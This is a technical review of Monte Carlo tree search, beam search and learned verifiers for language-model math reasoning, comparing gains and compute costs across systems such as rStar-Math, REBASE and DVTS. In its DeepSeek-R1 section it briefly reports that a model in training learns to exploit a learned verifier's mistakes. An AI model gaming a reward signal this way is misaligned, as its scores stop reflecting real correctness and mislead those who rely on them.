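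## Complete systems that report large gains from tree search

Researchers have reported gains of 30 points or more from systems that build Monte Carlo tree search around a small model. These systems usually combine the search with a trained verifier, and some also retrain the generator, the model that writes the steps. The final accuracy depends on all these parts together, so measuring what the search contributed requires experiments that change one part and leave the others alone.

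### Early systems: TS-LLM and rStar

Feng and colleagues built TS-LLM around an AlphaZero-style search with a learned value model. Their generator, a LLaMA2-7B model fine-tuned for the task, solved 41.4% of GSM8K with one greedy path of about 98 tokens and 51.9% with a search that used about 561 tokens per problem. But a weighted vote over independent paths reached 52.3% with 500 tokens, so on GSM8K a trained verifier was just as useful without a tree. Search did better than the vote on Game24, a puzzle in which the solver combines four numbers to make 24. It solved 63.3% with 412 tokens, while the vote solved 50.6% with 684.

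They also added the search's correct solutions to the training data and retrained both models once. The generator's greedy accuracy on GSM8K rose from 41.4% to 47.9%, and its accuracy with search rose from 51.9% to 56.5%. Fine-tuning on correct solutions from ordinary sampling raised greedy accuracy almost as much, to 47.5%, so tree search contributed little to the generator's improvement.

Qi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Reasoning Makes Smaller LLMs Stronger Problem-Solvers*, introduced rStar, which runs 32 rollouts with an ordinary small model and requires no training. The search uses five kinds of move: write the next step, write all the remaining steps, pose and answer a sub-question, answer a sub-question again, or restate the problem. The reward for a finished path depends on how strongly a majority vote supports its answer. A second model then receives the first 20–80% of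 each path's steps and completes the solution. If it reaches the same answer, the path remains a candidate.

| Method on MATH-500 | LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | Phi3-mini (3.8B) |
|---|---|---|
| One path | 17.80% | 32.20% |
| Vote over 128 independent paths | 33.80% | 45.60% |
| Vote over the tree's paths | 38.30% | 48.40% |
| Second model's check of the tree's paths | 42.94% | 48.60% |

Replacing the vote with the check added 4.6 points for LLaMA3 but only 0.2 points, a single problem, for Phi3-mini. The gain was probably smaller for Phi3-mini because it did the checking in both cases, and so was checking its own work in the second. Results on GSM8K fit this explanation. LLaMA3-8B-Instruct reached 88.70% there with a vote over the tree's paths, 88.78% when it checked them itself, 91.13% when Phi3-mini checked them and 92.57% when GPT-4 did.

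A strong checker also accounts for most of rStar's largest gain, from 12.51% to 63.91% for LLaMA2-7B on GSM8K. A vote over the tree's paths reached only 27.22%. The other 37 points came from checking with Phi3-mini, which solves 83.45% of GSM8K by itself with one path. Qi and colleagues also applied the check to 128 independent paths from the base version of LLaMA3-8B. This gave 85.06%, compared with 85.52% for the tree, whereas the tree had led by almost seven points under a plain vote.

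### rStar-Math: training on the search's own solutions

In *rStar-Math*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a generator and a verifier on data produced by tree search. They collected 747,000 mathematics problems with known answers. In each of four rounds, they used tree search to generate solutions to these problems, then trained a new generator and a new verifier on the results.

Each step in these solutions is a piece of Python code with the reasoning written as a comment. The system runs the code of all the steps so far and drops a candidate step if the program fails. This check does not catch wrong mathematics in code that runs. In one example from Guan and colleagues, the model calculates the missing corner of a parallelogram as (6, −1), although the problem requires the first coordinate to exceed 7. The code runs without an error, and the model corrects the mistake only in a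 later step.

Because the answers are known, every rollout during training ends with a reward of 1 or −1, so a step with 12 correct rollouts out of 16 has a value of (12 − 4)/16 = 0.5. Guan and colleagues considered these values too noisy to serve as exact training targets, but good enough to separate the best steps from the worst. For each position in the tree, they took the two highest-valued steps that led to right answers and the two lowest-valued steps that led to wrong ones. They trained the verifier on the four resulting pairs with the loss

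$$-\log \sigma(r^{+} - r^{-}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r^{+}$ and $r^{-}$ are its scores for the better and the worse step. Scores of 0.6 and −0.2 give a loss of 0.37, and so do 0.9 and 0.1, since only the difference matters. They call the result a process preference model. It outperformed a verifier that they trained to predict the values directly, though by a small margin: 89.4% against 88.2% on MATH-500 with the same generator and search. Luo and colleagues had found a ranking loss worse than soft labels, but they measured how well the verifier classified single steps, not how well it guided a search.

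The table shows how the models improved on MATH-500. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solved 58.8% with one greedy path.

| Round | Training problems that the search solved | New generator alone | New generator with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.2% | 69.6% | 75.2% |
| 2 | 66.6% | 73.6% | 86.6% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 75.8% | 87.0% |
| 4 | 90.3% | 78.4% | 89.4% |

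In the first round, the solutions came from DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a 236-billion-parameter model that scores 75.3% on MATH-500, so Guan and colleagues' claim that their method avoids distillation from superior models isn't quite true of that round. The 7-billion-parameter generator wrote the solutions from the second round on, and by the third it had overtaken the large model. The search used a lot of compute, taking about two weeks on 80 H100 GPUs in the first round and a week on 60 A100s in the last.

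### Where the gain in rStar-Math came from

Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 58.8% to 90.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 41.4% to 86.4% for Phi3-mini. The 7-billion-parameter model also scored 53.3% on the 30 AIME problems of 2024. The starting figures are for base models before retraining, writing one path, and the final figures are for retrained models with 64 searched paths.

| Model and benchmark | Base model, one path | Retrained generator, one path | Search, 8 paths (AIME: 16) | Search, 64 paths |
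|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 58.8% | 78.4% | 89.4% | 90.0% |
| Phi3-mini, MATH-500 | 41.4% | 68.0% | 85.4% | 86.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME | 0.0% | 26.7% | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| Phi3-mini, AIME | 3.3% | 10.0% | 40.0% | 43.3% |

The larger model gained 31.2 points on MATH-500, 19.6 of them before any search at test time. On AIME, training and search each contributed eight problems. Phi3-mini's result also depends on larger models, because it learned from solutions that the 7-billion-parameter generator wrote, and a 7-billion-parameter verifier guides its search.

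Search contributed to the training gain too. Guan and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on three sets of solutions from their own generators. The model reached 72.4% with correct solutions drawn at random from the third-round generator, 73.4% with the solutions a verifier ranked highest among 32 samples, and 78.4% with solutions from the tree search. The 31.2-point gain therefore consists of about 13.6 points from fine-tuning on ordinary samples, 6.0 from using search to write the training data, 11.0 from searching at test time and 0.6 from increasing the number of paths from 8 to 64. This split understates the role of search in training, since the third-round generator had learned from searched solutions.

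The 11.0-point gain also depends on a well-trained verifier. Guan and colleagues ran the search with the first-round generator, which solves 69.6% alone, and the verifier from each of the four rounds in turn. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 84.1%, 85.2% and 87.0%. Training the generator for three more rounds raised its accuracy by 8.8 points when used alone, but by only 2.4 with the best verifier. They conclude that once the generator is reasonably strong, the verifier sets the upper limit. Their four generators, from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, scored between 68.0% and 78.4% on MATH-500 alone and between 86.4% and 90.0% with the same verifier. The verifier may not be the only reason the scores became closer, since all four generators also learned from the same solutions.

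The best-of-N baselines are harder to beat than the base model. In the table, each baseline chooses among 8 paths, or 16 on AIME. Olympiad Bench is a set of harder competition problems.

| System | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Olympiad Bench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, one path | 82.6% | 6.0% | 41.6% | 95.2% |
| The same, best-of-N with a 72B verifier | 88.4% | 26.7% | 49.9% | 97.9% |
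| rStar-Math generator, one path | 78.4% | 26.7% | 47.1% | 89.7% |
| The same, best-of-N with a verifier for whole solutions | 82.6% | 26.7% | 55.1% | 92.3% |
| The same, MCTS with the step verifier | 89.4% | 50.0% | 65.3% | 95.0% |

The first row is the Qwen team's own fine-tuned version of the base model. Best-of-8 with that model scores within a point of rStar-Math on MATH-500 and beats it on GSM8K. rStar-Math has a large advantage only on the harder sets.

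The systems in the last two rows use the same generator, and the one with MCTS scores 6.8 points higher on MATH-500 and solves seven more AIME problems. But they differ in both verifier and search method, so measuring how much of the gain comes from the tree search would require another test in which the step verifier chooses among independent paths.

### What the rStar-Math curve measures

Guan and colleagues plot accuracy against the number of paths, from 1 to 64, for rStar-Math and for best-of-N with the Qwen models. With four paths, rStar-Math is already well ahead of the best-of-N baselines. After that, its accuracy levels off on most benchmarks. Going from 8 paths to 64 adds 0.6 points on MATH-500 and 0.3 on Olympiad Bench, and going from 16 to 64 adds one AIME problem. Only College Math, a set of university-level problems, keeps improving steadily, from 59.0% to 60.5%. More paths can't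 fix some of the remaining errors, because the system can't read figures and eight of the 14 AIME problems it missed were geometry problems that required one.

Part of the steep early rise comes from how paths are counted. The one-path result is the generator's accuracy with no search, while at four paths the system proposes and scores 32 candidates and makes four MCTS visits at every step. A searched path averages 5,453 generated tokens on MATH-500 and 15,693 on AIME, so 64 paths for one AIME problem take about a million tokens.

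Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey of these methods, argue that results from different papers are hard to compare because reported gains mix the size of the generator with the costs of scoring and checking. They propose that researchers report the parts separately and estimate the total number of operations per problem as

$$2P_g T_g + 2P_v T_v + C_{\text{check}},$$

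where $P_g$ and $P_v$ are the parameter counts of the generator and the verifier, $T_g$ and $T_v$ are the tokens they process, and $C_{\text{check}}$ is the cost of outside checks such as running code.

On MATH-500, one rStar-Math path takes about 150 trillion operations, excluding the Python checks, if the verifier reads each generated token once. One path of best-of-N with a 7-billion-parameter generator and the 72-billion-parameter verifier takes about 79 trillion, nearly all of them for the verifier, if an ordinary solution has 500 tokens. For the same number of paths, rStar-Math therefore generates eleven times as many tokens and uses about twice as many operations.

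A report like this can show that two 7-billion-parameter models together reach 90% on MATH-500, but it is much weaker evidence about how accuracy scales with test-time compute. The two curves differ in generator, verifier and tokens per path, so we can't attribute the gap between them to search. The flattening of the rStar-Math curve is better evidence because only the number of searched paths changes along it.

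### Why DeepSeek gave up on the same approach

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, tried a similar training loop for DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model and abandoned it. They prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps with tags, ran MCTS with a pre-trained value model to find answers, trained both models on the results, and repeated the process. Like other systems, theirs capped the number of continuations at each point in the tree, which could leave the search stuck among poor options. The value model guided every step but was hard to train well, and the loop couldn't keep improving the generator without a better value model.

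R1's developers also decided against process reward models in large-scale reinforcement learning, and instead rewarded the model mainly for correct final answers. They argued that general reasoning has no clear unit that counts as a step, that automatic step labels are unreliable while human labels don't scale, and that a model in training learns to exploit a learned verifier's mistakes. Retraining the verifier to keep up would take more compute and complicate training.

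Guo and colleagues describe their experience without giving measurements, and they say that their failures don't prove these methods can't work. They also accept that a PRM is good at choosing among finished answers and guiding a search, and that MCTS with a pre-trained value model can improve results at test time. Their disagreement with Guan and colleagues is therefore about the training loop. DeepSeek wanted a model for reasoning in general, while rStar-Math had an easier loop because its problems have checkable answers, its format of code and comments defines what a step is, and its verifier only has to rank steps.

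Both groups trained versions of Qwen2-Math-7B. Reinforcement learning on final answers, with no search, raised its single-path accuracy on AIME 2024 to 22.3%. Training on Guan and colleagues' search-based data raised it to 16.7%, a difference of fewer than two problems. With search at test time, Guan and colleagues' version reached 43.3% with 16 paths and 46.7% with 64.

The R1 report poses a stronger challenge to tree search at this scale. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's solutions solved 55.5% of AIME 2024 and 92.8% of MATH-500 with one path, while rStar-Math solved 53.3% and 90.0% with 64 searched paths. Voting over 64 of the Qwen model's paths raised its AIME score to 83.3%. The Qwen model had a far larger teacher, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. But the results show that a small model can match tree search with one long path, and that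 voting can still raise its accuracy substantially.

Voting raised R1's AIME accuracy from 79.8% to 86.7%. With 64 samples per problem, at least one sample was correct on 90.0% of the problems, so a perfect verifier choosing among those samples would have solved one more problem than the vote.

### Search inside training

Wei and colleagues find that researchers now use tree search both to improve answers at test time and to produce training data for generators and verifiers. The second use has spread from mathematics to instruction following, safety, medicine and chemistry. They consider test-time search most useful where the final result can be checked reliably, as in mathematics and programming, and a poor use of compute on easy problems or with a verifier whose scores are only weakly related to correctness.

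*DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses MCTS during reinforcement learning. The researchers started from Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B v2, a model that had largely stopped improving with ordinary reinforcement learning, and searched only on problems that it still usually failed. On a sample of very hard problems, one tree took about 18 minutes to build.

DeepSearch scores each finished path by comparing it with the known answer, instead of using a learned verifier, which DeepSeek found troublesome. It assigns 1 to a correct path and −1 to a wrong one, then passes this reward back along the path, giving later steps more weight. In a ten-step path, the third step receives 0.3 of the reward. Training then favors steps whose values exceed the average result of the tree. When a search finds no correct path, the model trains on the wrong path it was most confident about, as an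 example of what to avoid. The search chooses where to continue by comparing all the unfinished ends of the tree at once, instead of descending from the top on each visit.

At test time, the trained model writes one reasoning path without search, so the improvement comes entirely from training. Average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 61.70% to 62.95% after 330 GPU hours. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 61.78% with about the same compute and 62.02% with 1,883 GPU hours. Wu, Xuan and colleagues also claim a 72-fold improvement in efficiency, but that figure compares the 330 hours with the 24,000 spent training their starting model, which DeepSearch also needs.

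The gain of 1.25 points is small, and it came from changes to plain MCTS. The first version, which used a simple rule to update step values, lowered the average to 60.27% and MATH-500 accuracy from 92.24% to 87.00%. A new update rule raised the average to 61.38%, and giving each step its own credit raised it to 61.85%, the first version to beat the starting model. Adjusting how training scales that credit added about half a point, and the comparison across the whole tree added the last 0.63.

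## Voting and guided search compared at equal cost

Unlike the reports on complete systems, equal-compute studies fix the generator and the compute budget and vary only how the budget is used. Their results still depend on the baseline, since a plain vote is usually easier to beat than a weighted vote or best-of-N with a good verifier. The results also depend on what the budget includes, and most of these studies count only the generator's compute, even when the verifier is several times larger.

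### Beam search leads early, then loses its lead

Snell and colleagues ran one of the first of these comparisons in 2024, using PaLM 2 on MATH-500 with a budget of up to 256 samples per problem. Their baseline, which they call best-of-N, is a weighted vote over independent paths. The same PRM weights this vote and guides the searches, so the methods differ only in when they use it. The budget counts generated solutions but not the PRM's compute.

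They compared this vote with beam search and with lookahead search, a stand-in for MCTS that looked one or three steps ahead. Beam search was clearly more accurate than the weighted vote at small budgets. Its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and at large budgets it was often less accurate than the vote. Lookahead search was generally the least accurate of the three.

Lookahead search is at a disadvantage in this comparison because its extra steps count against the budget. The PRM's mistakes also seem to have hurt it. Some searches ended in repetitive steps that added no information, and others produced solutions of only one or two steps, presumably because the PRM scored such text too highly. A more thorough search finds more text that the PRM overrates. The experiment can't separate the two causes, since a longer lookahead both uses more compute and selects more strongly for high PRM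 scores.

The results differed sharply by problem difficulty. Snell and colleagues drew 2,048 samples per problem and sorted the problems into five equal-sized groups by the share of samples that were correct.

| Problems | Beam search compared with the weighted vote |
|---|---|
| Easiest two groups | Lost accuracy as the budget grew, while the vote did not |
| Third and fourth groups | Consistently more accurate |
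| Hardest group | Neither method made much progress |

On easy problems, the model already writes many correct paths, so searching more mostly finds paths that the PRM overrates. In the middle difficulty groups, correct paths are rarer, and steering the model toward them helps. Averaged over all problems, the two methods look about equal at large budgets.

A system that knew each problem's difficulty could therefore choose the better method for it. Snell and colleagues picked the best settings for each difficulty group on half of the problems and measured accuracy on the other half. With 16 samples per problem, this nearly matched a weighted vote over 64, a reduction in compute of up to four times. Grouping the problems by the PRM's average score, which requires no answer key, worked about as well at small compute budgets and less well at large ones.

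The fourfold saving doesn't include the compute used to measure difficulty. Sorting one problem by difficulty took 2,048 samples, and choosing the method saved 48 samples. Some of the 2,048 could also serve as attempts at the problem, but a practical system would need to estimate difficulty with far fewer samples.

The same researchers also compared extra test-time compute with a larger model. A model with $M$ times as many parameters costs about $M$ times as much to train and to run. If the smaller model spends the same total, it can multiply its test-time compute by

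$$M + \frac{3(M-1)}{R},$$

where $R$ is the number of tokens the model will ever generate divided by the number it learned from in pretraining. The 3 is there because training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating one. Their larger model had about 14 times as many parameters. The multiplier is then about 258 for $R = 0.16$, 63 for $R = 0.79$ and 16 for $R = 22$, so a model that will answer few questions can afford far more compute on each.

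Test-time compute generally did better than the larger model on easy and medium questions, and when $R$ was small. The larger model did better on the hardest questions and when $R = 22$. The larger model generated only one greedy path per question, and the formula has no term for the verifier.

### REBASE against a weighted vote

Wu and colleagues, also in 2024, measured budgets in FLOPs and compared independent sampling with REBASE, their method for dividing continuations according to PRM scores. All their experiments used one 34-billion-parameter PRM, which they trained on the Math-Shepherd dataset, whose step labels come from rollouts. The generators were much weaker than current models, and all solved less than half of MATH-500.

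With the same number of samples, REBASE was more accurate than either kind of vote over independent paths. The last row uses 8 samples per problem, and the others use 32.

| Generator | Independent paths, plain vote | Independent paths, weighted vote | REBASE, plain vote | REBASE, weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 36.1% | 39.7% | 44.1% | 45.0% |
| Llemma-7B | 41.0% | 43.5% | 46.1% | 46.8% |
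| Llama-3-8B | 35.4% | 39.5% | 45.2% | 43.7% |
| Llemma-34B | 39.9% | 41.0% | 43.9% | 42.9% |

The generator used 16–41% more FLOPs under REBASE than under independent sampling, so comparing them at equal numbers of samples slightly favors REBASE. But REBASE with 32 samples still beat a weighted vote over 256, scoring 45.0% to 42.8% with Mistral-7B and 46.8% to 45.5% with Llemma-7B. The gaps are eleven problems and about six, so the saving in samples is more impressive than the gain in accuracy.

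Both curves flattened on MATH-500, but REBASE's flattened at a higher accuracy. With Llama-3-8B, REBASE reached 47.4% with 128 samples, while the best result from independent sampling was 41.9%, using best-of-N with 256 samples. On GSM8K, REBASE gained only 0.5 points, reaching 90.2% against 89.7%. REBASE matched sampling on levels 1 and 2 of MATH and beat it on levels 3 to 5, whereas the beam search on PaLM 2 had fallen behind sampling on easy problems.

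### Adding the verifier to the bill

Wu and colleagues evidently leave the 34-billion-parameter PRM out of their FLOP counts. They list 109.2 trillion operations for both a weighted vote over 32 Mistral paths and a plain vote, which needs no verifier. One greedy path takes 3.4 trillion, so the total is about 32 times the compute for generating one path.

The missing compute is easy to estimate if the PRM reads every generated token once, which in a search requires prefix caching. Reading a token with a 34-billion-parameter model takes about 4.9 times as many operations as generating it with a 7-billion-parameter model.

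| Generator and method | Samples | Accuracy | Generator only (trillion operations) | With the PRM, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, weighted vote | 256 | 42.8% | 870 | 5,100 |
| Mistral-7B, REBASE | 32 | 45.0% | 136 | 800 |
| Llemma-7B, weighted vote | 256 | 45.5% | 1,000 | 5,900 |
| Llemma-7B, REBASE | 32 | 46.8% | 148 | 870 |
| Llemma-34B, weighted vote | 64 | 46.7% | 1,210 | 2,400 |
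| Llemma-34B, REBASE | 32 | 49.2% | 708 | 1,400 |

REBASE still uses less compute than a weighted vote when the PRM is counted, because both methods run the PRM and its compute grows with the number of tokens each method uses. With the two small generators, the weighted vote takes six or seven times as much compute as REBASE.

REBASE saves little compute compared with a plain vote. The 870 trillion operations it needs with Llemma-7B are enough to generate about 220 unscored paths, compared with 38 scored ones. REBASE is probably still more accurate, since even a weighted vote over 256 paths reached only 45.5%, and Wu and colleagues found weighted votes consistently better than plain ones.

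The omission also affects their claim that small generators are more compute-efficient. They report that Llemma-7B needs about half the FLOPs of Llemma-34B for similar accuracy. With the PRM included, a weighted vote over 64 paths from the larger model takes less than half the compute of one over 256 paths from the smaller model, and is slightly more accurate. A small generator needs more paths, and the large verifier has to process all of them.

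MCTS did worse than independent sampling at every budget Wu and colleagues tried on MATH-500, and they left it out of the GSM8K comparison because of its poor trade-off between compute and accuracy.

### Keeping the branches apart

Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute with open models* was a 2024 attempt to reproduce Snell and colleagues' results with public models. It tested Llama 3.2 1B on MATH-500 with up to 256 samples and five random seeds. As before, the budget counted generated solutions but not the PRM's compute. The plain vote gained little beyond about 64 samples. A weighted vote did better than choosing the highest-scoring solution, but its gains were also shrinking by 256 samples.

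Beam search with 4 samples matched best-of-N with 16, and beam search with 16 matched best-of-N with 256. With 32 samples, the small model reached nearly 55%, matching the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B with one path. Beam search kept its lead at larger budgets than it had with PaLM 2. But on the easier problems it again tended to do worse than best-of-N, and sometimes worse than a plain vote, especially at large budgets.

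One reason for this was visible in the trees. When one step received a very high score, all the surviving paths soon descended from it, and the search lost its variety. To counter this, the team used diverse verifier tree search (DVTS), which splits the budget into separate searches at the start.

Suppose the budget is eight samples and the beam width is four. In each round, ordinary beam search keeps the best two of all eight candidates, and both may descend from the same first step. DVTS splits the eight first steps into two groups of four and keeps the best step in each. The model then writes four continuations of each survivor, and DVTS again keeps the best of each four. Because DVTS compares steps only within a group, an overrated step in one group can't displace a step in the other. With a budget of 256, there are 64 groups.

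DVTS was more accurate than beam search at large budgets, mostly because it did better on easy and medium problems, but beam search was better at small budgets. With four samples and a width of four, DVTS has only one group, so it has no variety across groups to preserve. At 256 samples, its 64 groups produce independent answers, which makes the final vote more informative.

### Better verifiers and the 1B model that beat a 405B model

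The 2024 comparisons each used one PRM. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, tested seven PRMs with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and ten generators with 0.5 to 72 billion. They compared best-of-N, beam search and DVTS on MATH-500 and AIME 2024, mostly with 4 to 256 samples per problem. They did not test MCTS because Snell and colleagues had found lookahead search inefficient.

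Search usually beat best-of-N with the stronger PRMs and lost to it with the weaker ones. When Llama-3.1-8B searched with PRMs trained on data from Math-Shepherd or a similar project, RLHFlow, its accuracy stayed low, sometimes below that of a plain vote. With PRMs from the Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math families, its accuracy kept improving as the budget grew. Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to PRMs scoring text unlike their training data. A bad score does more damage in a search because it affects every later step as well as the final choice.

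Search beat best-of-N for small generators but lost to it for large ones. With the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, best-of-N was better at every level of difficulty. Liu and colleagues defined these levels by fixed thresholds, and called a problem hard if a single path solved it less than 10% of the time. Dividing MATH-500 into five equal groups, as Snell and colleagues did, would have put many easy problems into the "hard" groups, because the Qwen2.5 model solved 76.2% of the problems more than 80% of the time.

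The next table gives accuracy on MATH-500 for six of the ten generators. The last column gives the accuracy of the strategy chosen for each model.

| Generator | One path | Plain vote | Best verifier-based strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 31.6% | 47.2% | 76.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.0% | 39.0% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.4% | 58.4% | 78.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.8% | 66.4% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.8% | 83.6% | 91.0% |
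| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.8% | 87.2% | 91.8% |

The advantage over a plain vote falls from 29 points for the smallest model to less than 5 for the largest. If Liu and colleagues chose the strategies using the same 500 problems they measured the scores on, the numbers in the last column are also a little too high.

The result in the title needed 512 samples. With them, Llama-3.2-1B scored 72.2% on MATH-500, four problems more than Llama-3.1-405B, which scored 71.4% with one path. The 1B model's outputs sometimes lacked the marker for a final answer, so a separate 32-billion-parameter model extracted the answers, which may have raised the 1B model's score. On AIME 2024, the 1B model solved three of 30 problems (10.0%) with 512 samples, and the 405B model solved seven (23.3%). The 1B model had scored 16.7% with a smaller budget, so the extra samples did not help it on these harder problems.

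The 3B model gives a more convincing result, scoring 75.6% on MATH-500 and 30.0% on AIME and beating the 405B model on both. The claim that it also used less compute depends on whether the count includes the verifier. Liu and colleagues report $3.07 \times 10^{17}$ operations at test time for the 3B model and $4.25 \times 10^{17}$ for the 405B model, but do not mention the verifier in their comparison. If the first figure covers only the generator, a 7-billion-parameter PRM that read every token once would raise the 3B system's total to more than twice that of the 405B model, and a 72-billion-parameter PRM would raise it to more than 15 times.

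They also claim that small models reduce total compute by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Nearly all of the reduction comes from pretraining. The 405B model took about 225 times as much compute to train as the 3B model, and answering the benchmark questions took only a few millionths of the compute used to train the 3B model. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train and run the PRM.

The results with Qwen2.5-7B allow a fairer estimate of what a verifier adds. This generator reached 88.0% on MATH-500 with a PRM of the same size, compared with 83.6% with plain voting. Reading each token once with an equally large PRM takes about as much compute as generating it, so the system used roughly twice the compute per token and gained 4.4 points. Doubling the number of votes would have added much less, since accuracy from voting barely rises at large budgets. Replacing this PRM with the 72-billion-parameter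 one added another 3.0 points but took about ten times the verifier compute.

The choice of verifier can affect how many tokens a search uses as well as its accuracy, even when the number of samples is fixed. With the same generator and budget, searches guided by one RLHFlow PRM produced nearly twice as many tokens as searches guided by another. The first PRM was trained on solutions averaging 333 tokens and the second on solutions averaging 237, so each probably favored solutions similar in length to its training data.

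Verifier-based strategies did less well when compared with models trained to reason at length. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B scored 13.3% with one path and 36.7% with the largest PRM. A model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored 63.3% with one path.

### More solutions or more checking

The verifiers in these studies read a solution and return only a score. A generative verifier writes out its reasoning about a solution before judging it. This takes far more compute, and a system can average several such checks of the same solution, so it must divide its budget between solving and checking.

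If a check takes as many tokens as a solution, a budget of 32 solutions allows 32 votes, 16 solutions with one check each, or 8 solutions with three checks each. Written checks therefore have to improve the choice of answer enough to make up for having fewer solutions. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) compares these ways of dividing a fixed budget with a plain vote, counting the verifier's tokens. The plain vote was more efficient at most practical budgets. When written checks were used, it worked best to increase the number of solutions 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of checks per solution.

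*Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) cites measurements in which written verification needed up to eight times the compute of a plain vote to match its accuracy, and gained only a little with 128 times the compute. It proposes combining the vote with a verifier that gives a score without writing anything. On its own, such a verifier chose answers less accurately than a plain vote. Using its scores to weight the vote raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by up to 5.1% (between one and two of the 30 problems, if this means percentage points) for about 2% more compute. The combination also beat written verification at every equal budget below 22.5 minutes of computing time.

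These results explain why a verifier can use a negligible share of the compute in one study and most of it in another. A small model that scores each finished path once adds little to the compute needed for long solutions. A 34-billion-parameter PRM reading the output of a 7-billion-parameter generator uses several times as much compute as the generator, and a verifier that reasons in writing can use as much as generating another set of solutions. In *Solve-Detect-Verify*, Zhong, Li and colleagues try to reduce the compute used for written verification with a verifier that can switch between quick and careful checking.

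A guided search can also save compute by scoring less often. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) tests beam searches that score with the PRM after every one, two, three or four steps. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a small verifier, scoring every step worked well at low FLOP budgets, but less frequent scoring was more accurate at medium and high budgets. The same tendency appeared on AIME with every pair of generator and verifier. This fits the PaLM 2 experiments, where relying more heavily on the PRM helped only at small budgets.

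### The delay that sample counts hide

Independent paths can run in parallel, while ordinary MCTS makes its visits one after another. If a model writes 50 tokens per second and a solution has 500 tokens, 32 parallel paths take about ten seconds with enough hardware. Twelve MCTS visits that each write a full solution take two minutes, although they produce fewer tokens in total. Later visits are usually shorter because they reuse text from the tree.

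Kim and colleagues studied this problem in April 2026, using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B as generators and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM. MCTS with 12 visits generated fewer tokens than beam search with a beam size of 8 and was slightly more accurate. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 and on AMC 2023, a set of 40 competition problems.

| Method | MATH-500, Llama | MATH-500, Qwen | AMC, Llama | AMC, Qwen |
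|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 72.9% | 87.1% | 52.5% | 67.5% |
| MCTS, one visit at a time | 75.3% | 88.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| MCTS, stopping at a good enough path | 76.2% | 88.3% | 47.5% | 69.2% |
| MCTS, full system | 74.8% | 87.6% | 55.0% | 65.0% |

On MATH-500, MCTS beat beam search by about twelve problems with Llama and six with Qwen. Each of the AMC gaps was two problems. Beam search also appears to use more compute here than in earlier studies, partly because of how this group set it up. They write that its compute grows with the square of the beam size, which suggests that each of the eight surviving paths received eight continuations, or 64 candidates per round. The beam search on PaLM 2 would generate only eight per round for a budget of eight.

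Most MCTS requests finished in reasonable time, but a few took far longer. A search can stop early when it finds a path that scores above a set threshold, which saves compute on easy problems. On a hard problem, it may never find such a path, in which case it uses up all its visits. On a busy server, these long searches also delay other requests.

Kim and colleagues' system stops hopeless searches as well as successful ones and gives the freed hardware to other searches, which then run several visits at once. A search gets more hardware if it has waited a long time or if its best path already scores above 90% of the threshold. The slowest 1% of response times were up to 2.83 times shorter than with ordinary MCTS, and the server handled up to 2.44 times as many requests.

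The typical improvement was smaller. Stopping at a good enough path reduced the slowest response times by a factor of 1.38 on average, and the rest of the system reduced them by a further factor of 1.15, for a total of about 1.6. With Qwen on AMC, where most problems needed only a few visits, the server handled about 20% fewer requests when it ran visits in parallel than with early stopping alone.

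The researchers describe the full system as preserving accuracy. It scored 0.5 to 7.5 points lower than ordinary MCTS in all four columns, though any one of these differences could be noise. They attribute the changes to rounding errors that vary with the order of parallel calculations. Stopping at the first path above a threshold could also lower accuracy, since it gives the PRM's score more influence over the answer. Llama's drop from 57.5% to 47.5% on AMC is four problems, too few to tell whether stopping early lowers accuracy.

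Beam search had the longest delays in this test, even though it can generate its candidates in parallel. Its slowest 1% of response times were on average 1.64 times as long as those of ordinary MCTS. This is probably because the server was handling many requests at once. Beam search finishes quickly if it has the GPUs to itself, but when other requests are waiting, its many candidates take up capacity that those requests need.

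Kim and colleagues also used half of their four GPUs for the verifier, with two running the PRM and two running the generator. Token counts include neither the PRM's computation nor its hardware, but latency and throughput reflect both.

### Why two groups rate MCTS so differently

Kim and colleagues write that MCTS with a verifier is consistently more accurate than parallel methods such as best-of-N, but Wu and colleagues found MCTS worse than independent sampling at every budget. Their results conflict less than it seems, because Kim and colleagues did not test voting or best-of-N. They showed that MCTS beat one form of beam search, and they based their claim about best-of-N on earlier research. Cinquin and colleagues compared guided search with best-of-N on 23 benchmarks and found no significant gain from guided search.

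The experiments also differ in verifier quality. Wu and colleagues trained theirs on Math-Shepherd data, and searches with a Math-Shepherd PRM did poorly in tests by Liu and colleagues. Kim and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which Liu and colleagues call the most capable PRM of its size. MCTS needs a good verifier more than best-of-N does because it relies on scores for partial solutions at every visit.

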